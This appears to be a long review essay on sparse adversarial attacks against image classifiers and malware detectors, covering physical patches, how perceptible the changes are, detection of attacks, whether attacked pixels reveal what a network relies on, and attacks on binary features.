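The best-known patches differ from pixel attacks in scope as well as shape. Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017 as a universal pattern, meant to fool the classifier on any image and at any position. Most pixel attacks fit their changes to a single image, which is much easier.

In *Sparse-RS*, universal white-box patches of 50×50 pixels, or 5% of the image, made the network they were designed for choose the target class in 99.6% of trials on new images for VGG-16 and 94.9% for ResNet-50. Success fell to 3.3% or less when the patches were used on the other network. Universal frames worked equally well on new images, so a universal pattern does not have to be a compact square.

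A physical patch must also work under different camera angles and lighting, so designers usually optimise its pattern over many random rotations, sizes and brightness levels. This is harder than fitting pixels to one fixed image. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared such a patch with an equal number of randomly chosen pixels, and noted that this difference in training makes the two hard to compare.

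A patch can succeed without covering the object. The patches in LaVAN, a 2018 attack, covered only 2% of the pixels and none of the main object, according to *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* (2020). White-box frames two pixels wide fooled both networks in *Sparse-RS* every time while leaving the rest of the photograph untouched. Position still matters, however. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) found that optimising placement made 64×64 patches significantly more successful on both convolutional networks and transformers.

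Many published patches are also large. *IAP* (2025) compares several attacks using 84×84 patches, which cover 14% of an ImageNet photograph. Such a patch has about 350 times as many pixels as the 20 scattered pixels that flip most ordinary ResNet-50 predictions, so its high success rate is weak evidence of how few pixels an attacker needs.

### Stickers, dead pixels and lasers

Patches are the more realistic physical threat, because an attacker can print one and stick it on an object without touching the camera or the computer. The attacker also doesn't need to know which camera pixels the sticker will occupy. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested realistic-looking patches designed on convolutional networks against transformers, using images of people. The transformers failed to recognise the person in 40% to over 99% of images, depending on how they had been pre-trained. These patches transferred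 far better than the universal patches in *Sparse-RS*, but they only had to suppress the class "person", while the *Sparse-RS* patches had to produce one chosen class.

Ordinary image noise may make patches more effective. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that existing patches fooled a ResNet-18 on 46% of images, and on 77% to 78% when the images also contained noise. Noise causes some errors on its own, so part of the increase may not depend on the patch.

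Scattered changes are much harder to make in a physical scene than a patch. Zhong and Liu give the example of broken pixels on LED screens, but a camera filming the screen will blur each broken pixel and record it in a different place whenever the camera moves. A dead pixel in the camera's own sensor stays put, but it affects every image in the same way, while the attacks that need so few pixels are fitted to one image at a time. Resizing can also weaken scattered changes. Botocan and colleagues altered images after the model's preprocessing, but if an attacker can only submit a large photograph, shrinking it would blend single-pixel changes into their surroundings.

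A laser aimed at the hardware is more precise. In *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models*, Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2021) opened a microcontroller and focused an infrared laser on its flash memory. By moving the beam, they could turn any chosen bit of a 32-bit number from 0 to 1 as the chip read it, and with a second beam they could change two bits at once. In a separate software test, they flipped single bits in images given to a CIFAR-10 network. For a picture of a horse, 19 of the 240 possible flips in ten sensitive pixels changed the predicted label.

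Dumont and colleagues did not combine the two experiments into a laser attack on an image. Flash memory typically holds a network's weights, while a camera image passes through working memory. An attacker would also have to work out which bit to change before the network processed that image. Someone with this much access would gain more by attacking the weights. Dumont and colleagues cite a simulated attack that lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in its weights, without changing any image.

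## Can people see a sparse perturbation?

People can usually see an unrestricted sparse perturbation if they look for it, because a pixel that turns white or bright red stands out from its neighbours. An attacker can hide the changes by making them smaller and putting them in busy parts of the image, but then has to change many more pixels. Papers often describe such attacks as "imperceptible", a word that covers four different claims:

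- People cannot see the change.
- People see the change but take it for something harmless, such as dust or a faulty pixel.
- People still give the image its original label.
- Software that screens for attacks does not flag the image.

People who cannot see a change will give the image the same label, though the claims are otherwise largely independent. For example, a red pixel in a clear sky is easy to see, but people would still recognise the sky. There is strong evidence that people keep the original label after a sparse attack. Whether the other three claims hold depends on the attack and on the person or system examining the image.

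### A bright pixel on a wall and in gravel

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel from mid-grey (0.5 in every colour channel) to white (1.0). On a flat grey wall, the neighbouring pixels are all 0.5, so the white pixel is brighter than all of them by 0.5. In a patch of gravel, the neighbours might range from 0.2 to 0.8, and the white pixel would be only 0.2 brighter than the brightest of them.

Croce and Hein built an attack around this effect. For each colour channel of each pixel, it computes the standard deviation of three values in a row (the pixel and its left and right neighbours) and of three values in a column. It then limits the change as follows:

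σ = √(the smaller of the two standard deviations)

new value = old value × (1 + λσ), with λ between −κ and κ

The constant κ sets how large the changes can be, and was 0.4 in their CIFAR-10 tests. On the wall, both standard deviations are zero, so the pixel cannot change. In the gravel they are about 0.16 and 0.24, which makes σ about 0.40. The pixel's value can then vary only between 0.42 and 0.58, well inside the range of its neighbours.

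Using the smaller standard deviation also protects horizontal and vertical edges, where a stray pixel is easy to spot. At the side of a door frame, for example, brightness varies horizontally but not vertically, so the smaller value is zero. Taking the smaller value does not protect diagonal edges. The attack uses the same λ for all three channels, which mostly changes a pixel's brightness, not its hue.

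Hiding the changes requires altering many more pixels. On one photograph in the paper, the unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels and the hidden version changed 2.7%, roughly 70 times as many. An attack that applied the same cap to the change in every pixel also changed 2.7%, but Croce and Hein judged its changes clearly visible, partly because it altered uniform backgrounds.

The hidden attack also fails more often. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 88% accuracy, changing ten pixels without restriction lowered accuracy to 2.2%. With 100 pixels under the σ limit, a gradient attack lowered it only to 27.6%. A random search, which usually changed fewer pixels and made the changes harder to spot, lowered it to 52.4%.

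### Learned maps and joint limits

The σ formula uses only a pixel's immediate neighbours. *GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to predict where changes would be visible, giving every pixel a distortion score between 0 and 1. During training, the method adds random noise of up to 8/255 to the image, with less noise where the score is high, and a second network learns to distinguish the noisy image from the original. A penalty on high scores keeps the first network from giving every pixel a high score.

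The attack excludes the 30% of pixels with the highest scores on the map, gives full weight to the lowest 25%, and gives partial weight to the rest. It adds the pixels with the largest weighted gradients until the classifier fails, then restores any pixels it did not need to change. In a test that capped each change at 10 of the 255 brightness levels, using the map raised the median number of changed pixels from 161 to 222.5. The map is limited as a guide to human vision because it reflects which faint noise another network detects, which may differ from what people notice when a pixel turns white.

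Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, limit the number and size of the changes together. Their attack multiplies two arrays, a mask that selects features and a perturbation that sets how far each one moves:

altered image = x + s × p, with the sum of s at most k and every entry of p between −ε and ε

At each step, the attack finds the k features whose selection would help most and the best direction for each change, then moves both arrays part of the way toward those choices. It needs no separate projection because both sets of allowed values are convex.

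The table shows how the required number of changes grows as the cap on each change tightens. All three attacks were tested against Inception-v3 networks on ImageNet, and any wrong class counted as a success.

| Cap on each change, in brightness levels | SparseFool, median pixels | GreedyFool, median pixels | SAIF, feature budget with 100% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 255 (no cap) | 80.5 | 27 | 100 |
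| 100 | 94 | 41 | 200 |
| 10 | 615 | 222.5 | 3,000 |

Modas and colleagues found that SparseFool's pixel count hardly fell once they allowed changes of more than about 25 levels, and concluded that an attack doesn't need the full range of colours. But GreedyFool, which finds smaller sets of pixels, does benefit from larger changes. Its median number of pixels falls from 41 to 27 when the cap on the change rises from 100 to 255 levels.

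The SAIF budgets may understate the number of changed features. Imtiaz and colleagues describe k as a count of changed features, but their formula limits only the sum of the mask's entries, and 100 entries of 0.01 have the same sum as a single entry of 1. With k set to 1, they report flipping the classification of 91% of CIFAR-10 images. This is far more than Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack flipped, even though that attack could change all three features of a pixel.

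### Researchers judging their own pictures

None of these three papers tested whether viewers could see its changes to the images. The claim that people cannot see them rests on the researchers' own inspection of example images, and researchers disagree about very similar images.

Imtiaz and colleagues show targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs with a budget of 0.15% of the features and a cap of 100 brightness levels. They describe the changes as slightly noticeable on plain areas, such as a beige couch, and negligible elsewhere. In *AutoAdversary*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) also change 0.15% of the features, with a large cap (they give 128 levels as an example). They write that the human eye can easily see the difference, and they prefer a version that changes 4.36% of the features by smaller amounts. The two groups use different photographs and caps, but they also judge visibility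 differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether people can see dense perturbations. Dong and colleagues consider adversarial changes easy to hide from people because the changes are so small. Imtiaz and colleagues found dense changes of 10 levels noticeable, although that is barely above the usual research limit of 8.

### What studies with people found

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) measured how strong a sparse change has to be before people notice it. In one comparison, it changed 288 pixels in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eye. Viewers noticed the scattered pixels at a median strength of 62 and the pixels around the eye at 37.

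At equal strength, the two patterns have the same size under L0, L1, L2, L-infinity or any other pixel norm, so no such norm can explain the difference. An attack that changes an animal's face may therefore be easier to notice than you would expect from its pixel count. However, the comparison used one photograph and patterns that the researchers designed, so it does not show how often people would spot a real attack.

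Other work finds that pixel distances are poor measures of visibility. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) collected viewers' ratings of adversarial images and found Lp norms unsuitable for predicting how large a change looks. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) explains that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph changes a great many pixel values, but people hardly notice. Even so, according to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), most attacks use these norms as a stand-in for human perception. That paper includes people's judgements in the search for adversarial examples, which makes the search much slower.

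Instead of asking viewers, researchers often use LPIPS, a score that compares how a trained neural network responds to two images. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS tracked people's ability to notice changes fairly well across seven kinds of attack. These included L2 and L-infinity attacks, image compression, warping and recolouring, but no L0 attack. LPIPS scores for sparse perturbations, such as those Shirian and colleagues calculated for their L1 attacks, are therefore estimates that this study did not check against people's perception of isolated, extreme pixels.

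*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) provides more direct evidence on whether people keep the original label. It describes a study in which 349 people tried to recognise images with some pixels distorted.

| Share of participants who recognised the images | Share of pixels distorted | MNIST pixels | CIFAR-10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | below 5.61% | 44 | 57 |
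| 90% | below 14.29% | 112 | 146 |

The ten pixels that defeat an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on almost every image are far fewer than the number that begins to confuse people.

These thresholds apply only to the distortions people saw. Someone trying to mislead people could probably turn a handwritten 3 into an 8 by closing its open side with far fewer than 44 pixels. A limit on the number of changed pixels therefore does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same, but someone attacking a classifier has no particular reason to look for changes that also mislead people.

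The evidence that people would notice a change but dismiss it is weaker. Modas and colleagues consider a single altered pixel easy to ignore, and compare sparse perturbations to raindrops reflecting the sun on a stop sign. Croce and Hein mention dirt on a windscreen. The comparisons are plausible, but neither team asked viewers what they took the altered pixels to be.

### Hiding from software

Software may easily detect a change that people cannot see, and may miss one that they can. Dong and colleagues tested two detectors on attacked ImageNet photographs. One came from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. The other was a neural network trained to separate attacked images from clean ones, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

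| Attack | Pixels changed | Cap, in brightness levels | Steganalysis detection rate | Trained network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 80,372 | 1 | 99.4% | 86.2% |
| SparseFool | 81 | 255 | 74.4% | 97.7% |
| GreedyFool | 27 | 255 | 61.5% | 94.0% |
| GreedyFool | 222.5 | 10 | 54.0% | 67.9% |
| GreedyFool | 1,121 | 2.5 | 57.2% | 50.0% |

The steganalysis detector detected nearly all the dense changes of a single brightness level. It missed about a quarter of the SparseFool images, although Dong and colleagues call those changes obvious to a human. Its designers built it to find faint changes spread over many pixels, so it can miss a few extreme ones. The trained network detected most of the attacks with extreme pixels but did no better than chance when GreedyFool changed about 1,100 pixels by at most 2.5 levels.

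More recent detectors examine batches of images. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, compare a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using the classifier's internal features instead of raw pixels. They measure two things:

- how widely the features of the images in each set are spread;
- how much each image's features shift when the test adds a little random noise to it.

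The test then shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recomputes the combined difference each time. It flags the batch if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%.

On CIFAR-10, this test flagged essentially every batch of 50 images attacked with Sparse-PGD, whether the attack could change 10, 20, 50 or 100 pixels per image. It also flagged 81.5% of 65 videos altered by a sparse video attack, with no false alarms.

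Sparse perturbations may be easy to detect because they change many of the features that the detector examines. Croce and Hein had earlier measured this effect in a CIFAR-10 network, where a sparse attack changed an average of 0.21% of the input features but 19% of the values in the last hidden layer.

The near-perfect result applies to batches made up entirely of attacked images. Zhou and colleagues also tested batches of 50 that mixed ordinary images with ones altered by a dense attack. The detector flagged 90% of batches when 20 images were attacked, but only 35% when 10 were. A single attacked image among 49 ordinary ones would be even harder to detect.

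A dense attack designed to evade the detector lowered the detection rate from 100% to 82% for batches of ten, but barely changed it for batches of 20 or more. Zhou and colleagues report no such test for sparse attacks. Their detector responds to any difference between the two sets, so harmless changes, such as a new camera, could also set it off.

### Does it matter whether people notice?

Researchers disagree about whether an attack has to be hidden to be worth studying. Some argue that a visible change still exposes an error in the model if people keep the original label. If a few bright pixels make a network misclassify a stop sign, the network has relied on evidence that should not have determined the label. Drivers might well notice raindrops on the sign, but that would not help an autonomous vehicle that misreads it. Modas and colleagues give another example without deliberate concealment,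 in which a few colourful flowers in a field cause a drone to spray pesticide on healthy crops.

Others judge sparse attacks by what a real attacker would do. Croce and Hein consider unrestricted sparse attacks useful for testing how classifiers handle faulty pixels and dirt, but argue that an attack is much more realistic if its changes are both sparse and hard to see. Li and colleagues limit the size of each change because large ones are easy to spot. A related objection is that real attackers have easier options. Someone who can edit an image file could often submit a different picture, and someone with access to the hardware could attack the network's weights.

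The strength of these objections depends on the system. If a person reviews each image, a scatter of bright pixels could raise suspicion and reveal the attack. If software sorts millions of uploads without review, visible pixels may not matter. Nor can an attacker always substitute another picture, since someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs viewers to recognise it, and may not mind a few odd pixels.

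A visible perturbation can still show that a classifier is brittle, as long as people would give the image the same label. Testing only hidden changes would also miss much of the weakness. Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network against their hidden attack, which raised its accuracy under the gradient version of that attack from 27.6% to 62.8%. But when an attack could change ten pixels without restriction, the network's accuracy was only 5.6%, compared with 2.2% for the ordinary network.

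## Where do sparse attacks place their pixels, and does this show what a classifier relies on?

Sparse attacks often change pixels on the main object, and in pictures of animals those pixels tend to gather around the head. An attack searches for pixels where a new colour will change the classifier's answer, and the original colours there may have contributed nothing to that answer. The locations therefore don't support the conclusion, drawn in several papers, that the attack has found the parts of the image that matter most to the classifier.

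### Heads, wings and antlers

Modas and colleagues looked at where their SparseFool attack changed ImageNet photographs of animals. The pixels clustered around the head but did not consistently favour the eyes, ears or nose, and in many images they also spread over other parts. Across three networks, the pixels fell in the same general areas but in different arrangements. On CIFAR-10, some perturbations seemed to add features of the wrong class. When a bird was misclassified as a "plane", the changed pixels resembled wings or a tail, and when the wrong label was "deer", pixels near the head looked like antlers.

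These observations come from inspecting example images. Modas later called the link between the pixels and the image's content a "qualitative correlation", which is fair because the link isn't based on a count of how many pixels fell on a head.

*Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) introduced the interpretability score, which measures such overlap by comparing the changed pixels with a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a class's score. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) also uses the interpretability score, which approaches 1 when the highlighted region perfectly predicts where the changes fall. It describes some changes as suppressing the region that supported the original class and others as promoting a region that supports the target class.

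A high overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If the highlighted region covers 40% of the image, randomly placed pixels would land inside it about 40% of the time. The attack's own rules also affect the overlap. In *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021), an attack that changed groups of neighbouring pixels covered the most important parts of the object in five of six examples. When the same algorithm chose pixels individually, some landed off the object because changing pixels there did more to fool the network.

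### Moving a single pixel

One-pixel attacks make location easier to study because each attack changes only one place in the image. Vargas and Su (*Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, 2019) ran the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet and succeeded on 318. The successful pixels lay mostly near the centre of the image, while those from failed attacks were further out and more evenly spread.

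CIFAR-10 objects are usually near the centre too, so the pattern could mean that the attack tends to change pixels on the object. But it could also come from the network's design. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the layer below, and central pixels belong to more windows than edge pixels do. With 3×3 windows, a central pixel feeds nine units in the first layer, while a corner pixel feeds only four.

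Vargas and Su also traced how the change spreads by mapping, at each layer, the difference between the network's internal values for the original and altered images. In one successful attack, the effect grew from a single point to strongly influence more than a quarter of the last layer's map. However, failed attacks often spread just as far. One lowered the network's confidence in the right answer from 99% to 52%, and another only from 100% to 99%, although both had a strong effect on the last layer. Averaged over all 1,000 attempts, the maps for successful and failed attacks were hard to tell apart. The effect of one altered pixel can therefore spread widely through the network without changing its answer.

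Their most useful experiment took each successful change and applied it at a different pixel of the same image, without searching again.

| Where the change goes | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight neighbouring pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Location clearly matters, since the same change rarely works at a random pixel. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are whole windows, not single pixels, because neighbouring pixels feed many of the same units. This would explain why the change works much more often at neighbouring pixels than at random ones, and why two very different networks give similar figures. But a unit weights each position in its window differently, and moving the change by one pixel still made it fail about two thirds of the time.

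### On the object and off it

In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a segmentation tool to separate the object from its background in 500 CIFAR-10 images for each network, and checked the results by eye. They then ran the same evolutionary search on the whole image, the object alone and the background alone. The table shows how often the attack caused any wrong answer.

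| Network | Pixels changed | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 1 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 1 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 1 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16 | 3 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 51.4% |
| VGG-16 | 5 | 92.0% | 79.0% | 48.2% |

One-pixel attacks succeeded about twice as often on the object as on the background. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the object's pixels being more meaningful. But the rates aren't adjusted for how much of each image the object fills, and a larger region gives the attack more pixels to try. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) adds a third region of randomly chosen pixels to the same kind of comparison. If that region were the same size as the object, it would show how much of the difference comes from area.

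On VGG-16, attacks on the background succeeded less often with five pixels than with three, so the search must have missed some solutions.

With three pixels, object-only attacks succeeded on 79.6% of images and background-only attacks on 51.4%. These add up to 131%, so both must have succeeded on at least 31% of the images. Each of those images has at least two sets of three pixels that can change its classification, one on the object and one off it. An ordinary attack would return just one set, and the location of that set would be weak evidence of which region the network had used.

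### Obscuring noise and leading noise

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, argue that earlier attacks changed too many pixels to explain anything. Theirs starts with a dense attack and cuts it down:

1. A standard gradient attack shifts nearly every feature by up to 4/255.
2. The method gives each feature a weight and adjusts the weights to keep the image misclassified, with a penalty for every feature still in use.
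3. It discards features with low weights and enlarges the remaining changes.

On an ImageNet VGG-16, this leaves an average of 57 changed features. (The paper calls them pixels, but its percentages are shares of all 150,528 features.)

Lin and colleagues then used Grad-CAM, another type of heat map, to interpret two examples. In one, the classifier labelled an altered photograph of a candle "toilet tissue". Some of the changed pixels covered the wick, which the heat map had highlighted as important for "candle". They call these pixels obscuring noise. Others, which they call leading noise, fell within a shape like a roll of toilet tissue. They describe the same two types of noise in an image of a canoe that a ResNet-50 misclassified as a "wing". These types closely resemble the suppression and promotion described in 2019.

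Two pictures cannot show how common this pattern is, and the paper gives no overlap figures. It also doesn't test the two types of pixels separately. If the pixels on the wick hide the candle, inserting only those should lower the score for "candle", and inserting only the others should raise the score for "toilet tissue".

The heat map for the altered image is also weak support. If an attack raises the "toilet tissue" score by changing certain pixels, a map of what contributes to that score will tend to highlight them. The map shows where the attack added evidence for "toilet tissue", but not what the network used to recognise the candle.

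Some of the 57 features may be unnecessary. In the tests by Césaire and colleagues described earlier, another attack changed a median of 25 features on a VGG-16. The 57 is a mean, which a few difficult images can raise above the median, but the gap is still a reason not to read meaning into every changed pixel.

### A pixel that carried no evidence

The broader argument is that if changing certain pixels flips the prediction, the network must rely on them. In *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which covers 32 studies, Morshed, Islam and colleagues say the attack gives insight into how much individual pixels matter. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) says its grouped changes highlight the regions critical to the network.

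In the most natural sense of the word, a network relies on a pixel if the pixel's original content helped produce the answer, so that removing this content would weaken the answer. An attack can pick a pixel that the network does not rely on in this sense.

Suppose a classifier has three inputs between 0 and 1, and answers "cat" when

a + b − 3c > 0.5

and "dog" otherwise. The inputs a and b come from the cat's ears, and c is a corner pixel that was black, with a value of 0, in every training image. An input of 0 adds nothing to the score, so training never adjusts its weight. The −3 is simply left over from the random values the classifier started with. Now take an image with a = 0.8, b = 0.7 and c = 0.

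| Change to the image | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | cat |
| Set a to 0 | 0.7 | cat |
| Set b to 0 | 0.8 | cat |
| Set c to 1 | −1.5 | dog |
| Keep a, set b and c to 0 | 0.8 | cat |

A one-pixel attack must change c, because no change to a or b alone can flip the answer. But c contributed nothing to the answer "cat", and its value was the same in every training image, so it could not have helped to tell cats from dogs. All the evidence was in a and b, which the attack left unchanged.

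Nearly all pixels vary across real photographs, but the same thing can happen with an ordinary patch of sky. A bright red dot there may raise the score for "kite" even if the blue it replaced had no effect on the original answer. The attack then shows that the network is sensitive to red dots in that spot.

### How the search chooses the location

Attacks also differ in which pixels they can or tend to change. The last step of Lin and colleagues' method can change a feature by no more than its distance to the nearer end of the 0-to-1 range. A value of 0.3 can fall to 0 or rise to 0.6, while a value of 0 or 1 can't change. The attack therefore can't alter pure black or white areas, even if the network is sensitive to changes there, and it can make its largest changes in mid-tones.

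Other methods have different biases. SparseFool changes the features with the largest gradients first, although gradients don't reliably predict the effect of a large change. Croce and Hein's less visible attack is designed to avoid flat surfaces, so the presence of its pixels in fur or gravel is not evidence of whether the network depends on texture. Adversarial training can also change the pattern. Duhme and colleagues found that attacks on their adversarially trained networks spread over more of the image.

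### How few pixels are enough?

A different experiment keeps a few original pixels and hides the rest. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the sufficient input subset, a minimal set of features that lets the model reach the same decision when all the others are missing. To find one, the method repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal reduces the network's confidence least. The pixels that last longest form the subset.

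*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied this to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, replacing hidden pixels with the average colour of the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the classifier needed on average fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50, to reach 99% confidence. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on full images and on images reduced to 5% of their pixels.

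| Images used for testing | Trained on full images | Trained on the same type of image |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

Four people correctly identified only 19.2% of 100 searched images. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network treats pixels that make no sense to people as strong evidence for a class. On ImageNet, an Inception-v3 network needed about 9% of the pixels for 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the image borders. In an image of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist adversarial attacks also overinterpreted.

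Searching for a sufficient subset of pixels comes closer to showing what a network relies on, because the surviving pixels keep their original colours. However, an image can contain many sufficient subsets, and the search method affects which one is found. When Carter and colleagues used a faster, gradient-based search on CIFAR-10, the subsets shifted towards the edges of the image. With the original search, one network's subsets clustered along the bottom edge because of how the algorithm broke ties.

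The search chose each subset to support the first network's answer, so the arrangement of the surviving pixels may itself reveal that answer. Carter and colleagues see the accuracy of newly trained networks as proof that the subsets contain real statistical patterns, but those networks may instead be learning from this arrangement.

### Why sufficiency and vulnerability differ

In the three-pixel example, either a or b alone is sufficient when the other inputs are 0, but the vulnerable pixel is c. The two experiments pick out different pixels because the sufficiency test sets the remaining inputs to neutral values, while the attack sets a few inputs to the most harmful values it can find.

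Under a stricter definition, a set of features is sufficient if holding it fixed guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever values the other features take. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) explains that every such set must include at least one feature from every set that an attacker can change to flip the answer. Otherwise, the attacker could flip the answer while the sufficient set stayed fixed.

In the example, an attacker can flip the answer by changing c, or by changing a and b together. The smallest strictly sufficient sets are {a, c} and {b, c}, because fixing the pixels in either set blocks both attacks. Any pixel that can flip the answer alone, such as c, belongs to every strictly sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal flipping set.

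In this sense, we can validly infer reliance from vulnerability. But the inference shows only that the answer "cat" depends on c not turning white, which is a much weaker claim than that c helped the classifier recognise a cat. The result also covers every minimal flipping set, while an attack normally finds only one.

Carter and colleagues' subsets are almost certainly not sufficient in the strict sense. A subset of 51 pixels leaves 973 free on a CIFAR-10 image, and changing ten well-chosen pixels fools an ordinary network almost every time. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) relaxes the strict definition by letting the free features change only within a distance limit. A set is then sufficient if no adversarial example exists within that limit while the set's features stay fixed.

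### Controls that would support the inference

One test that could strengthen the case for reliance is to try the same values at random locations, as Vargas and Su did with single pixels. For larger sets, Modas and colleagues changed as many random features as SparseFool typically does, setting each to its minimum or maximum. This fooled four ImageNet networks on 9.6% to 18.2% of images, compared with 100% for SparseFool. Their test randomised both the values and the locations, so it can't separate their effects. Both experiments show that successful attacks are far from random, but c in the example would pass such tests too.

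Repeating the search from different starting points would show whether an attack selects the same pixels each time. Lin and colleagues averaged their comparisons over five trials but did not report how much the locations overlapped. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the overlap could be low, since for many images, attacks confined to entirely separate regions can each change the predicted class.

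If an attack's altered images also fooled other networks, that would help rule out accidents of one network's training, such as the leftover weight on c. The evidence so far is mixed. SparseFool's altered images fooled other ImageNet networks only 8.2% to 28.2% of the time, and Modas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations mostly depend on the network. Lin and colleagues report 55.1% to 99.1% for their attack, possibly because it starts from a dense perturbation, and dense perturbations often transfer well. Their comparison with other attacks looks less reliable, because they report a success rate of 19.2% or less for GreedyFool even on the networks it targeted directly, although GreedyFool keeps adding pixels until the classifier fails.

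Sufficient subsets also transfer poorly. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5% subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified those subsets with only 25.8% accuracy. Even networks with the same design and training data can therefore depend on different pixels.

The most direct test of whether a classifier relies on the attacked pixels is to replace them with neutral values, such as the average colour or the colour of their neighbours. If the network's confidence in the original class drops more than it does when random pixels are replaced, the original content of the attacked pixels mattered. If confidence stays the same, the attack worked because of the values it inserted. Modas and colleagues, Vargas and Su, and Lin and colleagues report no such test, although it would take only a few extra runs of the network for each image.

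## What changes when inputs are discrete, as in malware, tables and text?

Many inputs, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. An Android app either requests camera access or does not, just as a review either contains the word "dull" or does not. The natural way to measure an attack on such inputs is to count the changes. The attacker also faces constraints that barely arise with images, because an altered program still has to run, an altered table row has to describe something possible, and an altered sentence has to keep its meaning.

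### Why the count is the only measure left

When every feature is 0 or 1, each change has a size of exactly 1. An L-infinity limit below 1, such as 8/255, therefore permits no changes, while a limit of 1 permits all of them. The L0, L1 and squared L2 distances all equal the number of flipped features, so an L2 limit of 3 allows up to nine flips. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, rejected the L-infinity limit for this reason and used L1 to cap the number of features an attack could change.

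The distances still guide an attack's search differently. Gradient attacks pass through fractional values, which the attacker must finally round to 0 or 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested this step on an ordinary malware-detecting network. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded on 49% of malicious apps with the better of two common rounding rules, and on all of them with a rule that rounds the largest changes first and stops once the classification flips. Rounding did much less harm to σ-zero, which succeeded on 95% of apps with the better of the two common rules. A dense attack that fails on binary inputs may therefore have failed only at the rounding step.

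Binary inputs also make it easy to test every single-feature change. With 10,000 features, 10,000 runs of a detector show whether flipping any one of them changes its output. Testing every pair would take about 50 million runs, so larger reported minimums are still upper bounds on the number of flips needed, as they are for pixel changes in images.

### Malware and the rule against removing features

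Many Android malware detectors describe an app by a list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests, the system functions it calls and the web addresses in its code. In the dataset that Grosse and colleagues used, the list had 545,333 features, but the average malicious app had only 62. A newer benchmark described in *DeepTrust* (2025) has 1,461,078 features.

The attacker wants the detector to label a malicious app harmless while the app keeps working. Removing a feature may mean removing code that the app needs, so most studies allow only additions. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that adding is also easier than removing in compiled programs, because standard tools can add sections automatically, while removing some features requires the source code. It also points out that the size of a change is a poor guide to its difficulty for the attacker,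 since nobody looks at a program's binary content the way they look at a photograph.

The rule can matter a lot. For example, suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is above zero.

| Feature | In the app? | Weight | Effect of flipping it on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | +5 | −5 |
| B | yes | +2 | −2 |
| C | yes | −3 | +3 |
| D | no | −2 | −2 |
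| E | no | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| F | no | −1 | −1 |

The app's score is 5 + 2 − 3 = 4. If the attacker can make any change, one flip is enough, because removing A lowers the score to −1. If the attacker can only add features, D and E together lower it only to 0.5, and adding F lowers it to −0.5, so the minimum rises from one flip to three. If F were not in the detector's list, no number of additions would work, although removing A still would.

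Grosse and colleagues applied the add-only rule in one of the first studies of this kind. They adapted Papernot and colleagues' saliency attack to add one feature at a time, used only features declared in the app's manifest (a file that lists its components and permissions), and stopped at 20 additions. Across 35 networks, the attack fooled the detector on 35% to 84% of the malware that the detector had previously caught, with an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. Reducing the number of features did not generally help defend against the attack. When they trained networks on manifest features alone, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, probably because the detector then relied entirely on the kind of feature the attacker could add.

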